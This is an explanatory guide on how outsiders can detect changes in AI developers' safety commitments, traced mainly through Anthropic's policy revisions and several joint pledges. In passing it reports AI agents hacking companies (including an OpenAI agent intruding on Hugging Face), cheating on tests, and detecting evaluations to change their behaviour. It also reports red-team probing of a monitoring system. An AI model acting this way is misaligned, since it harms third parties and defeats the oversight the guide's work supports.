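# Detecting whether rival AI developers' safety commitments have changed over time

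## What safety commitments are, and why competitors need to know if they still hold

A safety commitment is an AI developer's public promise to do or not do something to reduce the risk from its AI systems. A developer might promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, or to stop training if its protections are not ready. Most commitments are voluntary, so the developer writes them, interprets them and can rewrite them. Several developers have also tied their promises to what their competitors do. Rivals, governments and independent groups therefore have practical reasons to check whether a promise still holds, and they usually have to do so from outside the company.

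### What a frontier safety policy contains

The most detailed promises are in frontier safety policies, in which developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI models name the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards each one triggers. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

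The core of such a policy is an if-then rule. If a model reaches a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer thinks new protections become necessary, the developer must put safeguards in place. Testing whether a model has reached a threshold is called evaluation. OpenAI's rule for biological and chemical weapons, in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, is typical. It sets a "High" threshold at a model that gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. The two main sorts of safeguard are security measures, which protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run), and deployment measures, which stop ordinary users from reaching the dangerous ability. OpenAI undertakes not to release a model at the High threshold until its safeguards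 sufficiently reduce the risk, and for a more extreme "Critical" threshold it requires safeguards during development as well.

A pause commitment is a developer's promise to stop training a model, or hold back its release, if the model reaches a threshold before the required safeguard is ready. The pause lasts until the safeguard is in place. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's early policy, which said the company would temporarily pause training if its models outgrew its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Meta wrote that it would stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if it could not make the model safe.

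Not every policy has all these parts. Of the twelve that METR compared, nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the developer to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. This matters because a developer that tests weakly can truthfully report that its model crossed no threshold. The policies also differ in how firmly they are worded. Meta wrote "will stop", while xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". All twelve policies provide for their own revision, so changing a policy does not by itself violate it.

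California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework of this kind and comply with it. Developers still choose most of the content, but ignoring their own framework can have legal consequences as well as embarrass them.

### Joint pledges, 2023 to 2026

A joint pledge is one text that several developers accept together, usually at a government's invitation. It tends to be shorter and vaguer than a company policy, which affects how much an outsider can check.

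In the first prominent example, the Biden White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies promised safe, secure and transparent development, and said they intended the promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. On a plain reading, federal regulation does not yet do so. Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* pointed out that the companies already tested their models before release, and that the text did not say what the testing would involve or who would do it. An observer learns little from seeing a company keep a promise to do what it already does.

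The pledge at the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 was easier to check, because it required companies to publish documents. Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds, and in the extreme case to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", in the words of a British government release that FE News carried as *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*. The thresholds were due before a summit in France in early 2025. METR tracks these frameworks on a page called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A version that already included frameworks from February 2025 listed four of the original sixteen companies as having published no framework: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. None of the four was among the twelve companies that METR counted as having published one in December 2025.

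On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the US Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could punish a company for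 breaking a public promise. However, Duball noted that Trump did not include the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

The newest text is the weakest of the four for this purpose. King Charles III launched the ten Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026, after the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, facilitated confidential talks among AI companies and others. The principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, according to the launch statement in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) lists one principle as saying that prudence at the technological frontier is common sense, and it is hard to think of a release decision that would plainly violate it. The companies helped draft the principles, but none has formally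 signed them or has to report on its compliance, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026). Freedom Bunker is a minor site, so this point needs a better source.

### Four findings, and why text and conduct need separate checks

An observer who examines a single promise can reach one of four findings.

- **Kept:** the promise still stands in the developer's published text, and the developer's conduct fits it.
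- **Openly revised:** the developer has published a change to the promise, and its conduct fits the new wording.
- **Abandoned:** the developer's conduct no longer fits the promise, and it had published no change beforehand that would account for this.
- **Restored:** after a revision or an abandonment, the original promise is back in force, in the text and in what the developer does.

A developer that deletes a promise altogether has "openly revised" it, provided it does so in public and in advance. The term doesn't imply approval. Some readers would call the deletion abandonment, and a rival who had counted on the promise loses it whether the deletion is open or silent. The distinction is useful because the developer announces an open deletion, whereas someone has to discover a silent one.

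These findings depend on two things that can move independently, the text of the promise and the conduct of the developer.

| | Conduct unchanged | Conduct weaker |
|---|---|---|
| **Text unchanged** | Kept | Abandoned, with the promise still on display |
| **Text weaker** | Openly revised, with no safeguard yet lowered | Openly revised if the new text came first; abandoned if the conduct came first |

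A company can weaken its written commitments without changing its conduct, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that the company had dropped its pause commitment but was not lowering any of its existing protections. Rivals would overstate the change if they read only the policy, but if they looked only at the protections, they would miss that they could no longer count on Anthropic's promise to pause.

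When both have weakened, the finding depends on the dates. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Anthropic showed more integrity by breaking its commitments officially than it would have by breaking them silently later. A quiet edit just before a release, thezvi thought, would have been even worse. Outsiders can tell these cases apart only if they have the old versions. Anthropic keeps a public list of its past versions, with effective dates and marked-up changes.

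A developer that weakens its conduct without changing its written commitments is the hardest case to catch, because comparing documents won't reveal the change. Conduct can also fall short of the text when commitments get stronger. Six companies took on a duty to have external auditors on the day they signed the Joint Commitment, but signing doesn't show whether they have acted on it.

### How a wrong reading can lower real safeguards

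A change in one developer's commitments can affect another's safeguards, because many developers consider their competitors when setting safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that, as of October 2025, the policies of at least six developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or by implication, to the risk of their models relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's 2025 policy let it lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, and OpenAI has a similar clause with conditions attached. Meta counted a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. Taken literally, this test would let a rival move a Meta model out of the critical category by releasing an equally dangerous one, though Williams and colleagues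 say it is unclear how Meta applies the test.

Such clauses, which depend on what competitors do, can also lead a developer to strengthen its protections. According to GovAI, when Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, it committed to matching competitors' protections where these are more effective and cost about the same. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

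These clauses have a sensible rationale. Safeguards take time and money, and one developer's restraint may protect very few people if an equally capable model is already available without safeguards. Anthropic adds that safety also suffers when a careful developer falls behind. But the argument only works if the developer has judged its rival correctly, and Williams and colleagues split that judgement into three steps, each easy to get wrong.

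The developer must first establish that the rival's model has crossed a dangerous threshold. This is difficult even with one's own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in 2025, it was still working out whether the model needed them. With a rival's model, the developer may have only press releases and benchmark scores, which can overstate what the model can do. Next, the developer must establish that the rival's safeguards are weaker, although companies keep some safeguards secret and others do not show in a model's behaviour. Lastly, it must show that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the total risk. This is often untrue, even when the developer is right about the rival's model and safeguards. Harms such as bad medical advice grow with the number of people who use a poorly protected model. If two models each have an independent 1%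 chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%, and with six models it is nearly 6%.

A mistaken conclusion at the first or second step can also become true. Suppose developer A wrongly concludes that developer B has dropped its protections against biological misuse, and A relaxes its own. B then tests A's model and correctly finds that its protections are weaker. B's policy has a similar clause, so B relaxes too. Both developers are now less careful, though neither intended to be, and anyone who examines B afterwards will think A was right from the start.

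The opposite mistake is also harmful. If everyone believes B still keeps a promise it has quietly dropped, a government may delay a law it would otherwise have passed, and A may keep planning as if B were still restrained.

### Who is watching, and what they can see

Rival developers have the most expertise and an obvious conflict of interest. They can probe any model on sale and read whatever its maker publishes, and they have occasionally evaluated models together. They cannot see unreleased models or internal pre-release checks. Williams and colleagues also expect bias, because companies may overrate their own safeguards and underrate everyone else's, and competitive pressure encourages both.

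Independent evaluators can see more than a developer publishes, but only if the developer invites them. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and those companies supply the access it needs. In one exercise, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities that nobody could have learned about from the published policy. However, evaluators may learn things they are not free to publish. An embedded evaluator, an independent assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, can see even more but may also have to keep more of it confidential.

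Only governments can compel disclosure, and only within the limits of their laws. Much of what lawmakers know still comes from public reports. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) cites accounts of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking real companies as a warning.

Watchdog groups mostly work by reading documents systematically. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares eight developers against the European Union's code of practice for AI, and gives the version and date of each policy it uses. This makes changes in wording easy to catch, but it is a poor way to tell whether a developer's conduct has changed.

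Journalists see little until an insider talks, but then they may learn what the documents leave out. According to Duball, The New York Times used company emails to report in September 2026 that staff concerns about model security at OpenAI had gone unheeded for months before the hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Nobody could have learned this from OpenAI's published policy.

### From a promise to a response

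No single observer has the whole picture, so the order in which they reason matters. They need to start with a baseline, the dated record of what a developer promised and usually did, because otherwise they would have to judge later changes from memory. Then they can collect evidence of conduct. A single lapse may be an accident or a sign of a new policy, so the next step is to model the developer as following a hidden strategy that may change, and to calculate how likely a change is given the evidence. Observers then have to rule out noise, such as a reworded sentence or a change in how someone measured. OpenAI's record over 2025 and 2026 is long enough to try the method on. If a developer says it has returned to restraint, observers need to confirm that too, though the evidence is often in places outsiders cannot enter. It makes sense to decide what to do about a rival only after these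 steps, but observers will usually have to decide before the evidence is complete.

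## Writing down what was promised, so that later conduct can be checked against it

A frontier safety policy mixes promises with predictions, explanations and hopes, often in the same paragraph. An observer who remembers only that "they said they would pause" is likely to misjudge the next version, because that summary leaves out the trigger and the exceptions. Recording each promise as a separate entry, with the same fields for every entry, avoids this problem. The work is tedious, but it should be done early, before a dispute over whether a developer broke its word gives people a reason to read the wording in the way that suits them.

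Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good document to practise on. Anthropic published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and the February 2026 version started a dispute about what the company had promised.

### What goes into an entry

Each entry has seven fields. The trigger is the event that brings the promise into force, and the required action is what the developer must then do. Scope covers the models and activities concerned. Strength of wording is the developer's verb, copied exactly. Conditions are the exceptions, including who decides whether they apply. The last two fields are the deadline and the observation that would show a breach, which is the most useful of the seven.

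The table shows these fields for three of Anthropic's promises. Anthropic calls its tiers of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, which it first activated in May 2025, is meant to stop determined misuse of a model and theft of its weights by most attackers less capable than a state targeting the company.

| Field | Pause in training (version 2.2) | Risk Reports (version 3.0) | Matching a rival's safeguard (version 3.0) |
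|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model in training is at least as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security, and that security is not ready | None; the duty recurs | "Strong evidence" that a rival has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost |
| Required action | Stop training until the security is in place and sufficient | Publish an assessment of the risks | Try to meet or exceed the rival's standard |
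| Scope | Training only; release has its own rules | All public models, and internal models that add significant risk | Safeguards against the risks Anthropic prioritises |
| Strength | "will" | "will" | "will make a significant effort" |
| Conditions | Anthropic might lower the required safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones | Anthropic may redact the public version | Anthropic need not delay training or release |
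| Deadline | At once | Every three to six months | None |
| Observation showing a breach | Internal records of continued training | Six months without a report | None available to outsiders |

The verb used to describe a commitment needs care. thezvi thought "intending" was the right word for what remained after version 3.0. A commenter preferred "Anthropic's policy is to do X", arguing that publicly adopting a policy means more than stating an intention, though nobody should assume the policy is permanent. An observer who records the original wording doesn't have to settle this.

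The same commitment can be worded more strongly in one place than in another. In the main table of version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it "will" complete ambitious security research projects when AI can automate research. According to a footnote, this column only summarises commitments made elsewhere. The matching item is a goal in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". The entry should use the weaker reading and note the conflict.

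An entry is much easier to judge when the commitment includes numbers. Version 1.0 required tests for dangerous capabilities every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and in the new version it lengthened the interval to six months. The lapse was trivial but indisputable, though outsiders learned of it only because Anthropic told them.

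### Promises that nobody outside can check

Outsiders can't tell whether some promises have been broken. The evidence of whether a company paused training exists but stays inside the company, where an embedded evaluator might see it. The promise to match rivals' safeguards is hard to check for a different reason, because it depends on Anthropic's own opinion of the evidence. A rival may think its safeguard is obviously better, but it can't prove that Anthropic has "strong evidence" of this.

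Commitments that almost any conduct would satisfy are even harder to check. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to "strive to avoid" making its Roadmap goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. An observer would have to know why a goal had changed to show that Anthropic had broken this promise. It can be just as hard to verify that a goal has been met. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met a Roadmap goal by completing an internal report on its data retention policies, which outsiders can't confirm for themselves.

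For an entry like this, the observer should write "no outside observation" in the last field, add the reason, name anyone who could check from inside, and leave the finding blank. Marking the promise "kept" because no breach has come to light would give the cleanest record to the developer with the most uncheckable promises. The observer should also note any indirect evidence. A delayed release, for example, may suggest a training pause that outsiders can't see, but it is weak evidence because releases slip for many reasons.

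### What changed between version 2.2 and version 3.0

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced version 2.2, which dated from May 2025. Anthropic then made four smaller revisions, ending with version 3.4 on 8 July.

| Status | Promise | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Changes up to version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Pause commitment | No training or release of models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | Delay promised only in two situations that depend on rivals | Anthropic added that it may pause in other cases too |
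| Dropped | Security against theft by states | Required, at minimum, at the upper AI research threshold | A recommendation for the whole industry | None |
| Kept | ASL-3 protections | Required, with detailed criteria | "will maintain or improve" | None |
| Redefined | AI research threshold | Two thresholds | One threshold | One threshold with two alternative tests |
| Added | Risk Reports | None | Every three to six months | Reports may describe the position up to 30 days before publication |
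| Added | Frontier Safety Roadmap | None | Public goals that do not bind | Anthropic declared two goals met |
| Added | Matching a rival's better safeguard | None | "significant effort", on "strong evidence" | None |

The pause commitment needs two entries. Version 2.2 opens with a general promise that Anthropic would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The detailed procedure for pausing, however, covers only ASL-3. By February 2026 Anthropic had been running ASL-3 protections for nine months, so that procedure had little remaining effect. A pause at the next level, which was the one people cared about, depended on the general promise and on a promise to specify the safeguards before training any model that needed them. GovAI accordingly writes that the old policy "implied" a pause. Anthropic dropped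 the general promise in 2026, and an observer who had recorded only the detailed procedure would have missed most of the loss.

The minor entries changed before Anthropic dropped the pause commitment itself, so anyone tracking them would have seen the preparations for a pause shrink first. In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. By version 2.2, it had dropped the promise about finances and promised instead to run exercises for scenarios that included a pause in training. Version 3.0 contains neither promise.

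Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required protection against theft by state-level attackers once AI could dramatically speed up AI progress. Version 3.0 lists a comparable standard, SL4, only among its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. SL4 is the second-highest of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute.

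Anthropic has kept its ASL-3 promise, but it has become harder to check. Version 2.2 set out what ASL-3 security involved, including an expectation that roughly 5–10% of employees would work on security or closely related areas. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises measures "equally or more robust" than before and warns that the specifics may change. Independent testers can still check one part by trying to get past Anthropic's filters for dangerous requests and answers, which it promises will be at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers.

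### A threshold that moved three times in five months

A developer can change a promise by changing the threshold that triggers it, even if the required action stays the same. Version 2.2 had two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic then had to write an "affirmative case" arguing that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals to an acceptable level.

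The upper threshold, AI R&D-5, was a doubling of the speed of AI progress. Anthropic measured this progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with gains from better methods. It estimated that from 2018 to 2024 computing power grew 4.2-fold a year, while better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8 and improvements made after the main training run a further factor of 3. Multiplying these gives growth of about 35-fold a year. At double the speed, two years of progress would fit into one, for growth of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

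In version 3.0 Anthropic kept a form of the upper threshold but removed the lower one. It also removed the duty to write an affirmative case, though GovAI notes that the Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis.

The remaining threshold then changed again. In April, version 3.1 clarified that the doubling referred to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Under version 3.4, Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. The threshold is not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown elsewhere, leaving the overall rate of progress unchanged. Anthropic acknowledged that the idea "has proven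 difficult to operationalize".

A statement that a model is below the AI research threshold therefore meant different things in January, March and July 2026. An entry needs to include the definition and its date, or an observer will compare statements that rely on different definitions.

The later revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that it consults on policy changes, the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it began requiring itself to disclose every redaction in the public reports, but it also weakened a February promise to share fully unredacted reports with all staff with regular clearance, replacing it with a promise to share them with at least 200 employees. A log needs to include both kinds of change to describe the period from February to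 July accurately.

### How the escape clause became the starting point

The competitor-contingent clause in Anthropic's policy began as a narrow exception. The main text of version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and said it would consult governments first. Ordinary competition did not justify loosening them. A footnote explains that Anthropic would not treat other companies' language models as part of the background risk, because a dangerous model elsewhere did not make a dangerous Anthropic model acceptable.

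According to GovAI, the second version of Anthropic's policy widened the exception that let the company lower its safeguards in response to a rival's weaker ones. In version 2.2, the rival only had to be about to pass a threshold, but its actions had to seriously endanger the world. Anthropic reasoned that lowering its own safeguards would then add little to the danger. If it used the exception, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. All of this was in a footnote to a paragraph about who approves changes to the policy.

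Version 3.0 has no such footnote, because Anthropic now starts from the lower level of safeguards. It promises to delay development and release in two situations. In the first, it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model (one that meets the AI research threshold) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue convincingly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If just one rival has a better safeguard, only the matching promise applies, and that doesn't require a delay.

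This reversal matters most when Anthropic cannot tell whether a competitor's safeguards are adequate. Under version 2.2, the high standard stayed in place because Anthropic had no grounds for using the exception. Under version 3.0, the lower standard stays because Anthropic has no grounds for applying its promise to match careful competitors. The lower standard also stays if a single competitor is careless, even if four others are exemplary. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

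Under the new arrangement, if Anthropic thinks the risk across the industry is high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to its rivals, its Risk Report must compare their safeguards with its own and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also list what Anthropic did to press for regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Observers should at least be able to check the report for this comparison, which would be a clear sign that Anthropic was relying on its competitors' conduct to justify its own.

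### Broken promise, or a condition made visible?

Anthropic defends version 3.0 mainly as an answer to a collective action problem, in which a careful developer that pauses alone falls behind and the least careful developers set the pace. It also cites experience, having hoped that a model crossing a threshold would produce evidence clear enough to persuade governments to act. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial did not settle whether the risk was high. Anthropic adds that one company might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels. RAND describes SL5, its top security level, as "currently not possible".

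In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, argues that the company had always reserved the right to revise it and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts, however, that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause alone, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

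Critics dispute that version 3.0 only brought an old condition into the open. thezvi reads the earlier footnote as a provision for emergencies, and the new text as allowing Anthropic to be the first to cross a dangerous threshold unless other developers have agreed to hold back. thezvi argues that because people had relied on the old promises, breaking them makes later agreements between companies and governments harder, even if the decision was right. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Another wrote that people had made career decisions on that basis. Karnofsky replied that such claims probably had some truth to them, but that few specified who had promised what.

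GovAI's reviewers first sided with the critics, then came partly round to Anthropic's view. They still think losing the pause commitment is a real drawback, because releasing a model in defiance of it would have brought public scrutiny, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. They doubt that admitting to unacceptable risk in a Risk Report would have the same effect. But they had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer Anthropic's decision to drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks over the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and either fallen behind or used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. They think whether this turns out well depends on how Anthropic carries out its decision and whether other companies copy the weaker promises without the added transparency.

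The coded entries show that the commitment was already conditional by version 2.2, as Anthropic's defenders say. Karnofsky's "always" fits version 1.0 less well, because that version had only the narrow exception for extreme emergencies. The broad exception for careless rivals was suggested in METR's original 2023 proposal for such policies, which Karnofsky quotes. Anthropic did not use the exception in 2026. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others press on without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". It rewrote the rule before the exception applied, and reversed the default. The finding for the pause commitment is therefore "openly revised", and the revision was large.

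Remarks by individual employees need separate entries, with the speaker, the date and, if available, the exact words. They are weaker evidence of what the company promised than a text approved by its board, but better evidence of what people relied on, which a baseline built only from documents will omit.

### The promise to define ASL-4

A smaller dispute raised the question of what counts as telling the public. In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Elsewhere in the document, it specified that it would define both the capabilities and the "warning sign" tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. When it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, critics pointed out that it had published no such tests.

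Anthropic's defence was that the 2023 text was out of date and that the current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Both points are correct. Version 2.2 links two thresholds to ASL-4, one for weapons and one for AI research, although for weapons Anthropic wrote only that it planned to specify the safeguards later. It had also withdrawn the 2023 promise in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025. In the changelog at the back of that document, it wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels.

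However, the entry for the same date on Anthropic's public page of updates calls the changes minor and describes the new thresholds without mentioning the withdrawn promise. A reader who relied on that entry would have believed that the promise still stood.

A changelog or a redline (a copy of the new text with the alterations marked) should count as notice in that it shows that the developer published the change, and when, which separates "openly revised" from "abandoned". But it does little to inform people, because hardly anyone reads one. Observers can therefore record, along with the date, whether the change appeared in the announcement, in the changelog, only in the redline, or nowhere. A developer that repeatedly announces its improvements but leaves its withdrawals to the changelog shows a pattern of disclosing withdrawals less prominently, even if every change was technically public.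 Observers also can't count on the developer to supply a redline. As of May 2026, Anthropic's page offered redlines for four versions, but none for 2.1 or 3.0, the two that removed the promises discussed here.

The documents don't show whether Anthropic met its original ASL-4 commitment before revising it on 31 March 2025. The original deadline was the training of an ASL-3 model, not its release. If Claude Opus 4 reached that level in training before the revision, Anthropic may have missed the deadline, but outsiders don't know the training dates. Anthropic could also argue that the trigger never occurred, since it had not decided that the model needed ASL-3. The right entry is "openly revised on 31 March 2025; earlier compliance unknown".

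### Changes made just before they matter

On 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick for getting past the filters than through an employee stealing the weights.

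The timing looks bad, but it fits two explanations. A developer that finds it can't meet a standard has a motive to lower it at the last moment. But developers also learn most about a threshold as they get close to it, so one acting in good faith may realise only then that a requirement is pointless. The date alone doesn't show which of these happened, whether the model was unsafe, or whether any actual safeguard got weaker.

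A late change shows that the old wording failed to constrain the developer when complying would have required the greatest sacrifice. It also denies outsiders the chance to object before the decision. Anthropic's own rules offer little protection against this. Version 2.2 required it to publish a new version before the changes took effect but set no minimum interval, and version 3.0 allows it to publish on the day they take effect.

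A better test is whether the release would have breached the earlier text. Karnofsky's account partly answers this for the insider rule. Some people had believed that ASL-3 was supposed to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky thinks would have been unrealistic in the time available. If so, the change mattered, because on the stricter reading Anthropic would have had to delay the model or miss its own standard. This is one insider's recollection, and he favours flexible policies, but it is more informative than the dates alone.

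The same test gives a mixed result for version 3.0. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before that version, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but reported that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. Version 3.0 then removed the threshold. The change came very late for this promise, although Anthropic had already published a report on the model's risk of sabotage, which covered some of the same ground as the affirmative case that crossing the threshold would have required. The change came earlier for the upper thresholds. Karnofsky, who had been pushing for it for about a year, wrote that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of crossing them within two years. Because a revision can be late for one promise and early for another, an observer should judge the timing separately for each promise.

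## Collecting evidence of what a developer does

Evidence of what a developer did is harder to get than a baseline of what it promised, because most of it comes from the developer or depends on access that the developer grants. Before relying on any of it, an observer should ask how easily a careless developer could have produced the same reassuring evidence.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an action that someone who was only pretending would lose too much by taking.

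Suppose a reputation for care is worth $50 million to a developer. A blog post about safety costs almost nothing, so careful and careless developers both publish one, and readers can't use it to tell them apart. Suppose also that giving outside testers two months of access costs any developer $10 million in delay and staff time, and costs a careless developer another $100 million because of what the testers reveal. A careful developer would still gain $40 million by granting access, but a careless one would lose $60 million, so it would keep the testers out. If the testers had to keep their findings secret, the careless developer would avoid the extra $100 million cost, and both would grant access.

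A law can discourage false statements by punishing them, but the penalties so far are small. New York's will be at most $1 million for a first violation and will apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Because that is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, bad publicity or a lawsuit from investors may be a stronger deterrent.

The table ranks eight signals from hardest to easiest to fake, where faking means that a developer looks restrained while its conduct gets worse. The ranking is a judgement, and the order of the middle signals is debatable.

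| Signal | What it measures | How often | Who controls it | What faking it would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Dangers the developer missed or left out | Some major releases | The developer grants access; testers write the findings | Fooling the testers, or keeping them quiet |
| Whistleblower accounts | The gap between public claims and internal practice | Unpredictable | Employees, and whoever receives their reports | Silencing everyone who knows |
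| Legal and securities filings | What a company or official will state formally | Regularly for listed companies, otherwise rarely | Company lawyers or public officials | Risking fines and lawsuits |
| Safety staffing and departures | The people and authority behind safety work | Continuously, but patchily | The developer, and staff who choose to leave | Paying salaries, or just renaming teams |
| System card | What the developer tested and found | Each major release | The developer | Leaving out bad results |
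| Time allowed for testing | The chance testers had to find problems | Each release, if anyone gives the dates | The developer | Counting early or superficial tests |
| Resources delivered | Computing power or money spent on safety | When the developer publishes a figure | The developer | Relabelling ordinary work as safety |
| Archived policy versions | The wording of the promise | Any day | The developer writes them; anyone can save them | Writing a sentence |

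### Signals that depend on other people

Outside testing deserves to rank first only if the testers have good access and can publish what they find. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, covered outside red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or to defeat its safeguards. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with the decision to release the model but thought Anthropic's process for judging the most serious risks was "breaking down". So genuine outside testing can be part of a process that is becoming less reliable.

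Testers may also learn more than they can publish. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the case in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see. METR later compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. It concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in the company's AI development, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

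METR takes no payment for this work, but developers give it access and free use of their models. Because developers can withdraw both, any evaluator in that position has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Evaluators also face a technical problem. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, so even full access to a model's weights and training records doesn't establish how it will act elsewhere.

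Whistleblowers may know only their own team's work, or have a grievance. Their accounts are also easy to count twice when others repeat them. On 24 July 2026, Reuters cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI had taken a week to notice that its AI agent was hacking Hugging Face. On 4 August, state attorneys general cited the Reuters report in a letter to OpenAI about the intrusion, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). Treating the letter as independent confirmation of the article would count the same unnamed sources twice. Hugging Face's own technical report, which the letter also cites, is a separate source.

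The letter, also a legal document, is good evidence that officials were concerned. OpenAI's reply would be better evidence of what OpenAI did, because misleading a prosecutor is a serious risk for a company. Companies that sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was preparing to do in November 2026, also make statements that investors can sue them over. However, lawyers write these documents defensively. A warning that the company "may" change its safety practices is often there to limit liability and doesn't show that anyone plans to change them.

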